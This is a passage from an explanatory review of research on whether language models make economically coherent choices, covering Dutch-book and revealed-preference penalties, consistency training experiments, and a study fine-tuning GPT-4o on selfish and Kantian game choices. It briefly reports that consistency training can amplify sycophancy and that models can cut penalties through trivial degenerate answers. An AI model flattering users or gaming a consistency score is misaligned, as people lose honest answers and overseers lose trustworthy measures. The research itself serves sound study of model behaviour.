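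GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the questions, which might have helped it. Nobody had yet given the test to people, so it is unclear whether an ordinary adult would score higher than 63.6%. Raman and colleagues regard their scores as lower bounds, because other prompts might get better answers from the same models.

### Do larger models have more coherent values?

A model might do badly on game theory problems and still have a stable preference ranking. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues argued that language models have stable values, which emerge as models get larger. They based this on a long series of forced choices that models made between arbitrary statements.

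In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) proposed a more demanding test. If a model really prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A when A offers more of whatever makes it desirable. For example, a model that would rather protect 100 hectares of forest than restore a famous painting should not choose the painting when the offer rises to 200 hectares. Ajayi and colleagues found significant incoherence of this kind even in the most capable models they tested, and greater capability did not seem to make models coherent.

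The two results don't necessarily conflict. A model could rank a fixed list of statements consistently, with 100 hectares above the painting and the painting above a new library, and still respond erratically when the number of hectares changes. The second test measures whether the model's choices follow the features that would give it a reason to prefer one option to another. It therefore seems a better guide to what a purchasing agent would do, since prices and quantities change all the time.

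A model with contradictory values would fail this test, but so might a model that has no preference between forests and paintings and answers arbitrarily because the experimenter demands an answer. The second model's preferences lack completeness. Small changes in wording could also change the answer.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) shows how to separate noise from lasting inconsistency in a model's probabilities. The test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of a cold front, an 80% chance of rain if the front comes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance of rain should then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. If its direct estimate is 40%, the gap is 12 points.

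The method is to measure the gap under three different wordings of each question. If the gap on question *i* with wording *k* is *r*ᵢₖ, the model of the errors is

*r*ᵢₖ = *μ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢₖ

where *μ*ᵢ is the lasting inconsistency on that question and *e*ᵢₖ is noise from the wording, with variance *σ*². Averaging the three gaps leaves a third of the noise variance. One therefore squares each question's average gap, takes the mean over all questions, subtracts *σ*²/3 and takes the square root, counting a negative result as zero. A model whose gaps are 12, −10 and −2 is noisy, while one whose gaps are 12, 11 and 13 is incoherent. An ordinary average of the gaps' sizes would combine the two faults. Nothing in the idea is specific to probabilities, and applying it to preferences would help to interpret results like those of Ajayi and colleagues.

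Models' choices can also be consistent with their beliefs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts and estimated their own chances of success. Their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates, meaning that each model acted roughly as if maximising the expected value of a utility function that rises with profit. But if a model's estimates are too optimistic, it can lose money on contracts that those estimates made rational to accept.

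### Reasoning before answering

Models appear to choose more consistently and calculate payoffs better when they are prompted to write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models chose among gambles. The models took the gamble with the highest expected value almost every time when they used chain-of-thought, but without it their choices were noisy and sometimes didn't reflect the probabilities at all.

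Raman and colleagues found large gains in avoiding some of the same human biases. One is the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure thing, which also explains Allais's pattern. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning raised its score for avoiding this effect from 0.08 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is random guessing. Ajayi and colleagues likewise found that models were less incoherent when they had time to reason than when thinking was switched off, though reasoning did not eliminate the problem.

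The answer template in Bini and colleagues' experiment asked for the choice first and a brief explanation afterwards, so the models chose before writing any reasons. That may be why the four-step expected utility procedure had so little effect. The trend toward human-like preferences is therefore best understood as a finding about answers that models from 2022 to 2024 gave without written reasoning first. The same models might have chosen differently if they had done the calculation before answering.

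## How would a dataset of economically coherent judgements be built?

To train a model toward economic rationality, a developer needs a large supply of decision problems and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. There are at least four ways to get both:

- State a utility function and calculate which choice maximises it in each problem.
- Collect economics problems with answers that a program can check.
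- Record what an ideal reasoner would answer, such as a program that follows Bayes' rule.
- Generate choice problems without any answers, and score only whether the model's choices are consistent with one another.

### Answers from a stated utility function

Suppose a developer decides that a model should value two goods by multiplying their quantities. With 12 to spend and prices of 1 and 2, the best purchase is six units of the first good and three of the second. A program can draw thousands of prices at random, solve each problem in the same way and write up the solutions as example answers for supervised fine-tuning. These answers satisfy GARP because they all maximise the same utility function. Researchers have fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a dataset of solved games built in a similar way.

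The developer has to choose the model's goals in advance, including how much it should value other people's money and how much risk it should accept. A model trained on answers that maximise its own payoff learns selfishness along with consistency. The problems also need unique solutions. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and the players' utility functions alone don't determine which one to use as the answer.

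One can also produce consistent answers without choosing a utility function. For each set of prices, a program draws random bundles until one satisfies GARP together with all the bundles it has already kept. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) used such data to train a model that forecasts demand.

### Economics problems with checkable answers

Raman and colleagues suggest that their STEER benchmark could be used for training as well as testing. They see the areas where a model does badly as opportunities for fine-tuning and for curating new datasets, but they did not try this themselves.

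When economic theory allows several right answers to a question, Raman and colleagues ask for a particular kind, such as a Nash equilibrium strategy. They wrote five templates for each combination of element, subject and difficulty, so a developer could easily generate many more questions. At the error rate their checkers found, the full set would contain roughly 360 faulty questions. These would hardly affect an average score, but a model trained on the set would learn from them.

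Fine-tuning on a benchmark also spoils it as a test, because the model may memorise the answers. A partial remedy is to train on some subjects, such as job offers, and test on others, such as medical devices. The choice of subjects matters because GPT-4 Turbo picked the option with the highest expected value much more often for some subjects than for others, and least often for medical treatments.

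These problems also suit reinforcement learning because a program can mark the answers. A model called Recon was trained on economics problems. Whoever writes the answer key still has to take a position on disputed questions. STEER's key is based on indifference to risk and counts a dislike of unknown probabilities as a bias, so a model trained on it would learn those attitudes along with the mathematics.

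### Demonstrations by an ideal reasoner

An online grocer might want to predict whether a customer will buy the cheapest coffee. If half of its customers are bargain hunters, who buy the cheapest brand 80% of the time, and the other half buy it 40% of the time, a new customer has a 60% chance of buying it. If she does, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is a bargain hunter from one half to two thirds. The chance that she buys the cheapest brand next time is then ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 40%, or about 67%. A training example would pair her purchase history with this 67% prediction.

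The prediction is right given the evidence, even if she buys an expensive brand next. A developer who trained on actual purchases would need many more examples to teach the model the same thing, because each purchase is only a yes or a no. But someone must specify the starting probabilities and how each type of customer behaves, which is easy in an invented problem and rarely possible in a real one. Andrews cites an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which training on a Bayesian program's predictions greatly improved models' probabilistic reasoning, and the gains carried over to new tasks.

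### Scoring consistency without an answer key

In *Revealed Rationality* (first circulated in February 2026 and revised that August), Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes doing without answers altogether. His proposal relies on representation theorems, which state that an agent's behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some utility function, some set of probabilities, or both would explain it.

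Afriat's theorem, for example, shows that some utility function explains any set of choices that satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A developer can therefore train a model toward zero GARP violations without an answer key or a specification of what the model should value. Passing an improvised list of consistency checks doesn't guarantee that such a utility function exists. A developer might check that a model never prefers both A to B and B to A, but miss a cycle through five options.

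The theorem has to apply to a finite set of answers. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for decisions under uncertainty concern an agent's preferences between all conceivable options, and no one can ask a model that many questions. Andrews therefore uses results from revealed preference theory, which apply to limited records of choices. A thorough test still takes more questions than most human participants would answer, but a program can easily put them to a model.

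The first of three steps is to generate problems whose logical structure is clear from how they were made. For probability problems, the developer divides the possible outcomes into cases and combines the cases into events, such as rain tomorrow in Boston but not in New York. For budget problems, the developer draws prices and incomes. Andrews suggests using many settings, from groceries to retirement savings, and perhaps having a second model search for problems that expose inconsistencies.

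The model then answers in a fixed role, for example as a forecaster assessing the weather. The role is fixed because consistency is required only within a single decision-maker, and a model playing a cautious pensioner need not make the same choices as one playing a gambler. Roles can also affect how consistent a model is. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which expert personas, such as "biotechnology expert", made models substantially less likely to satisfy GARP.

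Finally, a program calculates a penalty from the whole batch of answers. The developer can report it as a test score or use it in training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training of this general kind. They point out that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning judge each answer separately, so neither can detect two plausible answers that contradict each other. One of their proposals is to maximise

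ordinary objective + *λ* × consistency score

where *λ* determines how much consistency counts. They also describe a hard constraint, under which only fully consistent models are acceptable, and a method that moves the model toward the nearest distribution of answers that meets the requirement. Andrews regards his penalties as instances of this programme in which the theorems settle which kinds of consistency to require.

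### The Dutch-book penalty

For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's stated odds. A bet of size *b*ᵢ on event *i* costs *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the model's probability, and pays *b*ᵢ if the event happens. A negative *b*ᵢ is a bet against the event. The penalty is

*L* = max over bets *b* of [min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)], with Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

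where *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the bettor's result in the worst outcome, and the maximum is over all the bets she could place. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. By de Finetti's theorem, *L* is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

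In the earlier example, a forecaster gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain. A bettor stakes 0.5 against each. If it rains, she loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the first bet and wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on the second. If it stays dry, the two results are swapped, so she gains 0.1 either way.

No other bets could guarantee her more. If the forecaster lowered both probabilities by 0.1, they would be coherent and her guaranteed profit would be zero. Changing each probability by 0.1 changes the result of bets totalling 1 by at most 0.1, so her guaranteed profit before the change was at most 0.1. In general, *L* is the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, where size means the largest change to any single probability.

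*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated this penalty for 15 models that forecast next-day stock returns. One forecast gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. By staking a third on the fall, a third on the rise and a third against the combined event, a bettor would gain 0.0111 whatever happened.

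The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. That correlation doesn't show that training a model to be coherent would make it more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar's further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B suggest that a useful dataset would ask about closely linked events one at a time, with distracting details in some of the prompts. The model's incoherence almost vanished when they asked about all 14 events in one query, but it appeared when each question came in a separate session, which is closer to ordinary use. Questions that linked two stocks or several days made it worse, as did irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Some remarks increased it about tenfold. Random variation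 wasn't the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

The number of possible outcomes limits how many events a batch can include. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have 2³⁰ possible outcomes, more than a billion, so a developer has to use smaller groups of related questions.

### The budget penalty

For budget choices, Andrews uses 1 − CCEI. The two shopping trips with a CCEI of 0.8 would earn a penalty of 0.2. In February, Andrews wrote that this penalty is zero if and only if the choices can be explained by a utility function. He corrected this in August, because the claim fails when two bundles cost exactly the same. Here is an example with an income of 12 on both trips:

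| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of (2,5) | Cost of (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (2,5) | 12 | 12 |
| (2,1) | (4,4) | 9 | 12 |

On the first trip, the agent chose (2,5) when its budget was exactly enough for (4,4). On the second, it chose (4,4) when (2,5) was cheaper. Together, these choices violate GARP. But if the budgets shrink even slightly, (4,4) becomes unaffordable on the first trip and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 1 and the penalty is zero.

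Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the prices are independent random draws from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that question. A developer should therefore avoid round-number prices and ask about each budget in a separate session. If one prompt contained all the budgets, the model's choice on one trip could depend on the prices of another.

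Economists have also proposed money pump indices, which measure how much money a trader could extract from an agent's inconsistent choices. These indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly. The CCEI is better suited to training because it changes continuously with the choices, so small improvements can increase the reward.

Echenique's objections to the CCEI still apply. The index depends only on the worst contradiction in the data. Echenique's shoppers Alice and Bob both score 0.8, so training on the index would not reward Bob for becoming as steady as Alice. The Dutch-book penalty has a similar weakness. When Andrews and Sarkar pooled the separate questions about two stocks, the combined score was the larger of the two stocks' scores. A model with one serious contradiction would therefore get no credit for fixing minor ones.

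### The penalty for beliefs and preferences together

Choices can satisfy GARP without reflecting any stable beliefs. Suppose a model divides a budget between two securities, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it stays dry:

| Budget | Price of rain security | Price of dry security | Rain securities bought | Dry securities bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
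| 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the second portfolio would have cost 28 at the first prices, more than the budget of 10. But a person who dislikes risk would need contradictory beliefs about the weather to make them. With the budget of 10, she buys more of the rain security although it costs twice as much, so she must think rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. With the budget of 20, she buys more of the dry security at equal prices, so she must think dry weather is at least as likely as rain.

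In 2015, Echenique and the economist Kota Saito found the exact condition for avoiding such conflicts. An agent that maximises expected utility buys each security up to the point where

*p*(*s*) = *μ*(*s*) × *u*′(*x*(*s*)) / *λ*

Here *p*(*s*) is the price of the security for state *s*, *μ*(*s*) is the agent's probability for that state, *u*′(*x*(*s*)) is the value of an extra dollar when the agent already receives *x*(*s*), and *λ* is the value of an extra dollar of budget. The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is never worth more when the agent has more money.

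To test for a conflict, one lists pairs of payoffs with the larger on the left. Each state and each purchase decision must appear as often on the left as on the right. One then divides the left price by the right price in each pair and multiplies the results. The probabilities and the values of *λ* cancel, leaving only ratios of *u*′. None of these exceeds 1, so the product of the price ratios can't either. In the example, the pairs are 4 in rain with 2 in dry, and 12 in dry with 8 in rain. The price ratios multiply to 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, which violates this limit. Echenique and Saito also proved the converse, that if no such product exceeds 1, one set of probabilities and one utility function explain all the choices.

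Andrews turns this pass-or-fail condition into a graded penalty by ignoring pairs of nearly equal payoffs. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, a pair counts only if *e* times the larger payoff exceeds the smaller. *E* is the largest *e* at which no violation remains, and the penalty is 1 − *E*. In the example, the pair of 12 and 8 stops counting when *e* falls to ⅔, so *E* is ⅔ and the penalty is ⅓.

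The February version scaled the prices instead, so the purchases affected the index only through the order of the payoffs. A model that moved from 12 dry and 8 rain securities to 10.1 and 9.9 would not have reduced its penalty. Under the August definition, the same move cuts the penalty from 0.33 to about 0.02.

Andrews knew of no earlier test of this condition on a language model's choices. One limitation is that the test infers beliefs only from purchases, so a model would pass if it wrote that the chance of rain was 90% but consistently bet as if it were 10%.

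### Trivial rules, rewordings and unknown odds

The simple rule of spending half the budget on each good satisfies GARP. With two securities, it also passes the joint test, because it is the best policy for someone who considers the two states equally likely and whose utility is the logarithm of money. Certainty about a single outcome passes the Dutch-book test. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

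These shortcuts matter more in training than in testing, because a model can lower its penalty by adopting one. Asking about more events rules out some shortcuts. For example, answering 50% to everything is coherent for rain and no rain, but not for three outcomes of which only one can happen. But certainty about one outcome remains coherent however many events the developer adds. Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, and Andrews also intends his penalties as a supplement.

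Training for consistency can also strengthen a fault a model already has. Pres and colleagues cite Africa and Mani (2026), *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, as evidence that in models created for controlled experiments, such training can amplify sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

A model may also give different answers when a problem is reworded, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did when researchers changed how prices were worded in its budget tasks. Andrews would count this as a violation. A developer would write several descriptions of each formal problem and include the answers to all of them in the batch. Someone then has to decide which descriptions are equivalent. For example, a user's remark that she feels optimistic about a stock is probably irrelevant to its return, but it might reflect something she knows about the stock.

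Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences in models that learn from text. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Three quarters of those who assert it write formally, and three quarters of those who deny it write informally. A model that predicts text perfectly should give the claim a probability of 75% in a formal context and 25% in an informal one, because a writer's style is evidence of whether they assert the claim. But the style of a user's question is not evidence of whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not close the gap, so Dragonevskiy argues for a training term that compares answers across wordings.

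Full expected utility also rules out ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, an ambiguity-averse person prefers to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, because it would have to be below one half for the bet on red and above one half for the bet on black.

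A developer who wants to permit this behaviour can choose weaker axioms. Under maxmin expected utility, for example, an agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probabilities least favourable to it. Economists have tests of such theories for finite sets of choices. Echenique and Saito also have a version of their condition for agents who value money more in some states than in others, such as after a house fire.

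### Has anyone trained a model this way?

Andrews reports no training run, and neither do Andrews and Sarkar, but the latter suggest using the Dutch-book program as a reward because it scores a whole set of answers exactly, without a separate model trained to judge them. A brief search found no training run that used the budget penalty or the joint penalty. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), nobody had even applied GARP tests to models trained with some of the newer methods for learning from human preferences.

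Some related training has worked. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model when the rules it states for itself correctly predict its behaviour. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes made a model's probabilities more coherent, although coherence was not the aim.

Dragonevskiy trained models with a Dutch-book penalty. This single-author preprint is only indirect evidence about economic choices, because it concerns true-or-false statements. In the main experiments, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to judge whether statements were true. Some runs added a penalty for the profit a bettor could make from two kinds of contradiction. If the model gives a statement probability *p* and its negation *q*, the profit is |*p* + *q* − 1|/2, which is 0.1 in the rain example. If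 it gives the same statement probability *p* in one question format and *r* in another, the profit is |*p* − *r*|/2.

The penalty reduced the median profit from negations from 0.237 to 0.003 on statements that were not in the training data. But in two of the four runs, the model achieved this by becoming less accurate. Dragonevskiy found that when the model failed, it either gave everything a probability of 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

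Dragonevskiy then added an accuracy term, (*p* − *t*)², for statements known to be true (*t* = 1) or false (*t* = 0). Eight of ten runs now met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The averages over all ten runs were:

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on facts only | With Dutch-book penalty and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
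| Mean profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The accuracy term accounted for part of the improvement. Without the Dutch-book penalty, it lowered the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not improve agreement between formats, so the penalty seems to have taught the model something that training on correct answers did not.

In another experiment, Dragonevskiy tried something close to Andrews's idea of a second model that searches for inconsistencies. A small neural network received both genuine Dutch books and decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to place 75% of its stakes on the genuine ones, up from about half, and training against it reduced contradictions about as well as the exact calculation had.

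The results were weaker on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Over four runs, the profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit across formats fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the target. In one run, accuracy on new facts dropped to 51%. The 7B model was already nearly certain about most of the test statements before this training, so its low initial incoherence scores were partly due to overconfidence.

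## What happened when GPT-4o was trained on the choices of a self-interested agent?

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on the choices of *Homo economicus*, a model agent that maximises its own payoff. They fine-tuned another on the choices of *Homo moralis*, a model agent that also gives weight to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. They trained each copy on 400 solved versions of a single game, then tested it on that game, two other games, dilemmas about self-driving cars, and a market with one competitor.

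### The three games

The games and the human data come from Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, a laboratory experiment with 112 participants. Each game has two players and six sets of payoffs. Four numbers of points define the payoffs, with T greater than R, R greater than P, and P greater than S:

- Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma: one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before making their own. Both get R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T.
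- Trust game: the first player can decline to invest, which gives both players P. If the first player invests, the second can return some of the money, which gives both R, or keep it all, which gives the second player T and the investor S.
- Ultimatum game: the first player can offer an equal split, which gives both R, or an unequal one, which would give the proposer T and the other player P. The other player can accept the unequal split or reject it, which leaves both with S.

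A payoff maximiser needs to predict the other player only when moving first. With trust-game payoffs of 80, 60, 30 and 20, for example, investing is worthwhile if the chance of getting money back is above one in four. When moving second, a payoff maximiser defects whatever the first player did, keeps all the money in the trust game, and accepts every unequal offer, because P is greater than S.

### GPT-4o before training

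Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 18 scenarios in 50 separate sessions. In each scenario, the model stated what it would do in both roles and guessed what percentage of other participants would make each choice. The researchers also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason before answering. These are the average rates of each choice:

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
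|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 1% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 1% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 0% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 100% |

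GPT-4o cooperated far more than people and hardly responded to payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, between 18% and 43% of people cooperated when moving first, depending on the payoffs, compared with 94% to 100% for GPT-4o. Raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made little difference. The main exception was the most unequal ultimatum offer, 85 points against 15, which GPT-4o accepted only 54% of the time, compared with 81% for people.

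The prompt had told the model to make whatever decisions it thought would maximise its points. Van Leeuwen and Alger gave their participants no such instruction, so the human comparison is inexact, but the instruction makes GPT-4o's generosity more surprising. With the original human instructions, GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of cases after the other player had defected, up from 2% with the points-maximising prompt.

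GPT-4o also guessed that only 53% of others would cooperate first, although it did so 97% of the time. People's guesses were close to their own behaviour. Lu and colleagues call this an inconsistency between beliefs and actions, but a generous person can coherently believe that others are less generous. GPT-4o's choices when moving second are stronger evidence against payoff maximisation, because it gave up points that it could have had for certain.

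o3-mini behaved almost exactly like a payoff maximiser with no special training, and o4-mini's results were nearly the same. Both expected others to defect and keep the money but to accept unequal offers, and given those expectations their choices were close to optimal. Part of their advantage may come from reasoning. Lu and colleagues limited answers to 20 characters, so GPT-4o couldn't write out a calculation first, whereas o3-mini and o4-mini reason internally before they answer.

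### Asking GPT-4o to be selfish

Describing the desired preferences in the prompt is cheaper than fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as "a purely self-interested participant" and earn as many points as possible. Its rate of cooperating when it moved first in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 66%, but its average rate of cooperating after the other player had cooperated was still 100%. In one scenario, this meant taking 45 points instead of 90. It also returned money in 97% of trust games.

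Another prompt instructed the model to consider whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player acted the same way. Cooperation stayed near 100%, but acceptance of unequal ultimatum offers fell from 92% to 52%.

Lu and colleagues conclude that prompts of this kind change the model's surface behaviour without making it follow the decision rule the prompts describe. They didn't test prompts that set out the calculation step by step. They accept that a more elaborate prompt might produce the right choices, but they regard that as writing the decision rule into the instructions.

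### The two utility functions

A strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma has three parts: what to do when moving first, what to do after cooperation and what to do after defection. Lu and colleagues write 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, so 1|0|0 means cooperating first but defecting in both cases as second mover. *Homo economicus* chooses the strategy *x* that maximises

*u*(*x*, *ŷ*) = Σ *η*(*x*, *ŷ*, *ζ*) × *π*(*ζ*)

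where *ŷ* is the agent's beliefs about the other player, *ζ* is a complete sequence of moves, *η* is the probability of that sequence and *π* is the agent's own payoff from it. The sum is over all possible sequences, with the agent equally likely to move first or second.

*Homo moralis* maximises

*u*(*x*, *ŷ*) = (1 − *κ*) × Σ *η*(*x*, *ŷ*, *ζ*) × *π*(*ζ*) + *κ* × Σ *η*(*x*, *x*, *ζ*) × *π*(*ζ*)

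The second sum replaces the agent's beliefs with its own strategy, so it gives the payoff the agent would get if the other player used the same strategy. This resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed this kind of agent in 2013. Lu and colleagues gave the moral part a weight, *κ*, of 0.5.

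All the training examples assumed that 33% of other players cooperate first, 28% cooperate after cooperation and 11% cooperate after defection. These are the average guesses that Van Leeuwen and Alger's participants made about one another. One example had payoffs T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. Moving second, a selfish player defects in both cases, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. Moving first, the expected payoffs are:

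- Cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
- Defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

The selfish answer is therefore 1|0|0. Cooperating first is in the agent's own interest here because the other player might reciprocate, and if they don't, the agent gets 34, only slightly less than the 38 from mutual defection.

*Homo moralis* would choose 1|1|0 in the same game. Averaged over both roles, 1|0|0 earns 51.16 against the expected opponent and 1|1|0 earns 49.68, so cooperating after cooperation lowers the payoff by about 1.5 points. But each player would get 81 if both used 1|1|0, and an average of only 62 if both used 1|0|0. With equal weights on these two payoffs, 1|1|0 scores 65.3 and 1|0|0 scores 56.6.

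### The 400 examples

A program generated a different set of payoffs for each training example and solved the game. Each example described the agent's goals, the rules and the payoffs, then gave a model answer that showed the calculation before the strategy. Lu and colleagues then used OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to reproduce these answers.

In many games, agents with different motives make the same choice. To make the examples more informative, Lu and colleagues calculated what other types of agent, such as altruists and people who dislike inequality, would do. They kept a game only if the target agent's strategy differed from all the others. These filtered games made up 320 of the 400 examples for each agent, and the other 80 were random.

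The selfish agent's two second-mover answers were 0 in every example, because T is always more than R and P is always more than S. Only its first answer could vary. But whenever a selfish agent would choose 0|0|0, so would an agent that hates earning less than the other player, so a filter that separates those two types keeps only games in which the selfish answer is 1|0|0. Lu and colleagues say that they included many games where cooperating first was the best response, to separate these types. If they applied the filter strictly, at least 320 of the 400 answers were identical, and a model could have done well in training without comparing any payoffs.

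The moral agent's examples had a different flaw. The template printed in the appendix puts some of the terms for the two first moves under the wrong headings, so the written reasoning is harder to follow than the final answer.

### What the trained models chose

Lu and colleagues call the two trained models the rational agent and the moral agent. "Selfish agent" is a more exact name for the model trained on *Homo economicus*, because a coherent agent needn't be selfish. The table gives average rates over the six scenarios of each game:

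| Choice | Payoff maximiser | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates first | depends on beliefs | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 0% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 0% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | depends on beliefs | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 0% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
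| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | depends on beliefs | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 100% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Fine-tuning worked best in the game used for training. The selfish agent never cooperated as second mover, whereas the original GPT-4o almost always cooperated if the first mover had.

The same agent always cooperated as first mover, which didn't fit its stated beliefs. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it guessed that 50% of others would cooperate if the first mover cooperated, and 47% if the first mover defected. Cooperating would then earn 0.50 × 45 + 0.50 × 10 = 27.5 points, and defecting would earn 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15, or about 50. Under its stated beliefs, defecting would earn more in all six scenarios. Under the beliefs used in training, defecting would earn more in five of the six, though in one by only a tenth of a point.

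Lu and colleagues acknowledge this failure and suggest that the many examples of first-mover cooperation caused it. The selfish agent answered 1 to the first-mover question in all 18 scenarios of the three games. It seems to have learned the usual answer, 1|0|0, better than the calculation that produced it. The test conditions may also have contributed. Lu and colleagues say they tested the trained agents under the same conditions as GPT-4o, so the 20-character limit presumably prevented the agents from writing out the reasoning they had learned.

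In the trust game, the selfish agent was only partly self-interested. Investing fitted its stated beliefs in five of six scenarios, but it also returned money in 55% of cases, which never benefits a payoff maximiser. It returned money more often when keeping it was worth 90 points than when it was worth 80. In one scenario, it did so 82% of the time, even though this meant getting 50 points instead of 90. An agent that cares about inequality might behave this way, because keeping the money leaves the investor with only 10 points in the 90-point scenarios, compared with 20 in the 80-point ones.

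The trust-game results also need caution because the prompt, as printed in the appendix, contradicts itself. It first states that the second player has a choice only if the first player chooses RIGHT, but then lists the payoffs as though that choice came after LEFT. This could explain some of the model's odd answers.

Training made GPT-4o less selfish in the ultimatum game. It had accepted 92% of offers before training, but the trained selfish agent accepted only 56% of the same offers. The agent accepted every offer that left it 40 or 35 points and 96% of those that left it 30, but only 24% of offers of 25 points, 14% of offers of 20 and none of the offers of 15. Rejection left it with 10 points, so it lost between 5 and 20 points each time it rejected an offer. Lu and colleagues describe the 56% rate as high and consistent with the agent's beliefs, but rejecting an offer was against its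 interest whatever it believed about the other player.

The agent's equal offers make sense given its prediction that only 41% of others would accept an unequal split. But people accepted 91% of unequal splits. An 85–15 offer to those people would have earned about 71 points on average, compared with 50 for an equal split.

The rejections may have occurred because both second-mover answers had been 0 in every training example. An answer of 0 meant taking more points in the Prisoner's Dilemma but rejecting points in the ultimatum game.

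The moral agent responded more intelligently to payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In five scenarios it always cooperated when moving first and when responding to cooperation. In the scenario with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it cooperated in response to cooperation only 32% of the time. The theory predicts this drop, because two players who always cooperated would get 45 each, while two who cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second would average 50. Lu and colleagues also trained a version without identity cues, which in this scenario defected when moving first, defected after cooperation and cooperated after defection (0|0|1). This counterintuitive strategy is the best one for *Homo moralis* under the training beliefs, by about 0.02 points.

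But the moral agent also rejected about half of all unequal ultimatum offers, even though Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer. Once both players offer equal splits, there is nothing to accept or reject, so the moral part of the utility function gives no reason to reject an unequal offer. The selfish part gives a reason to accept it.

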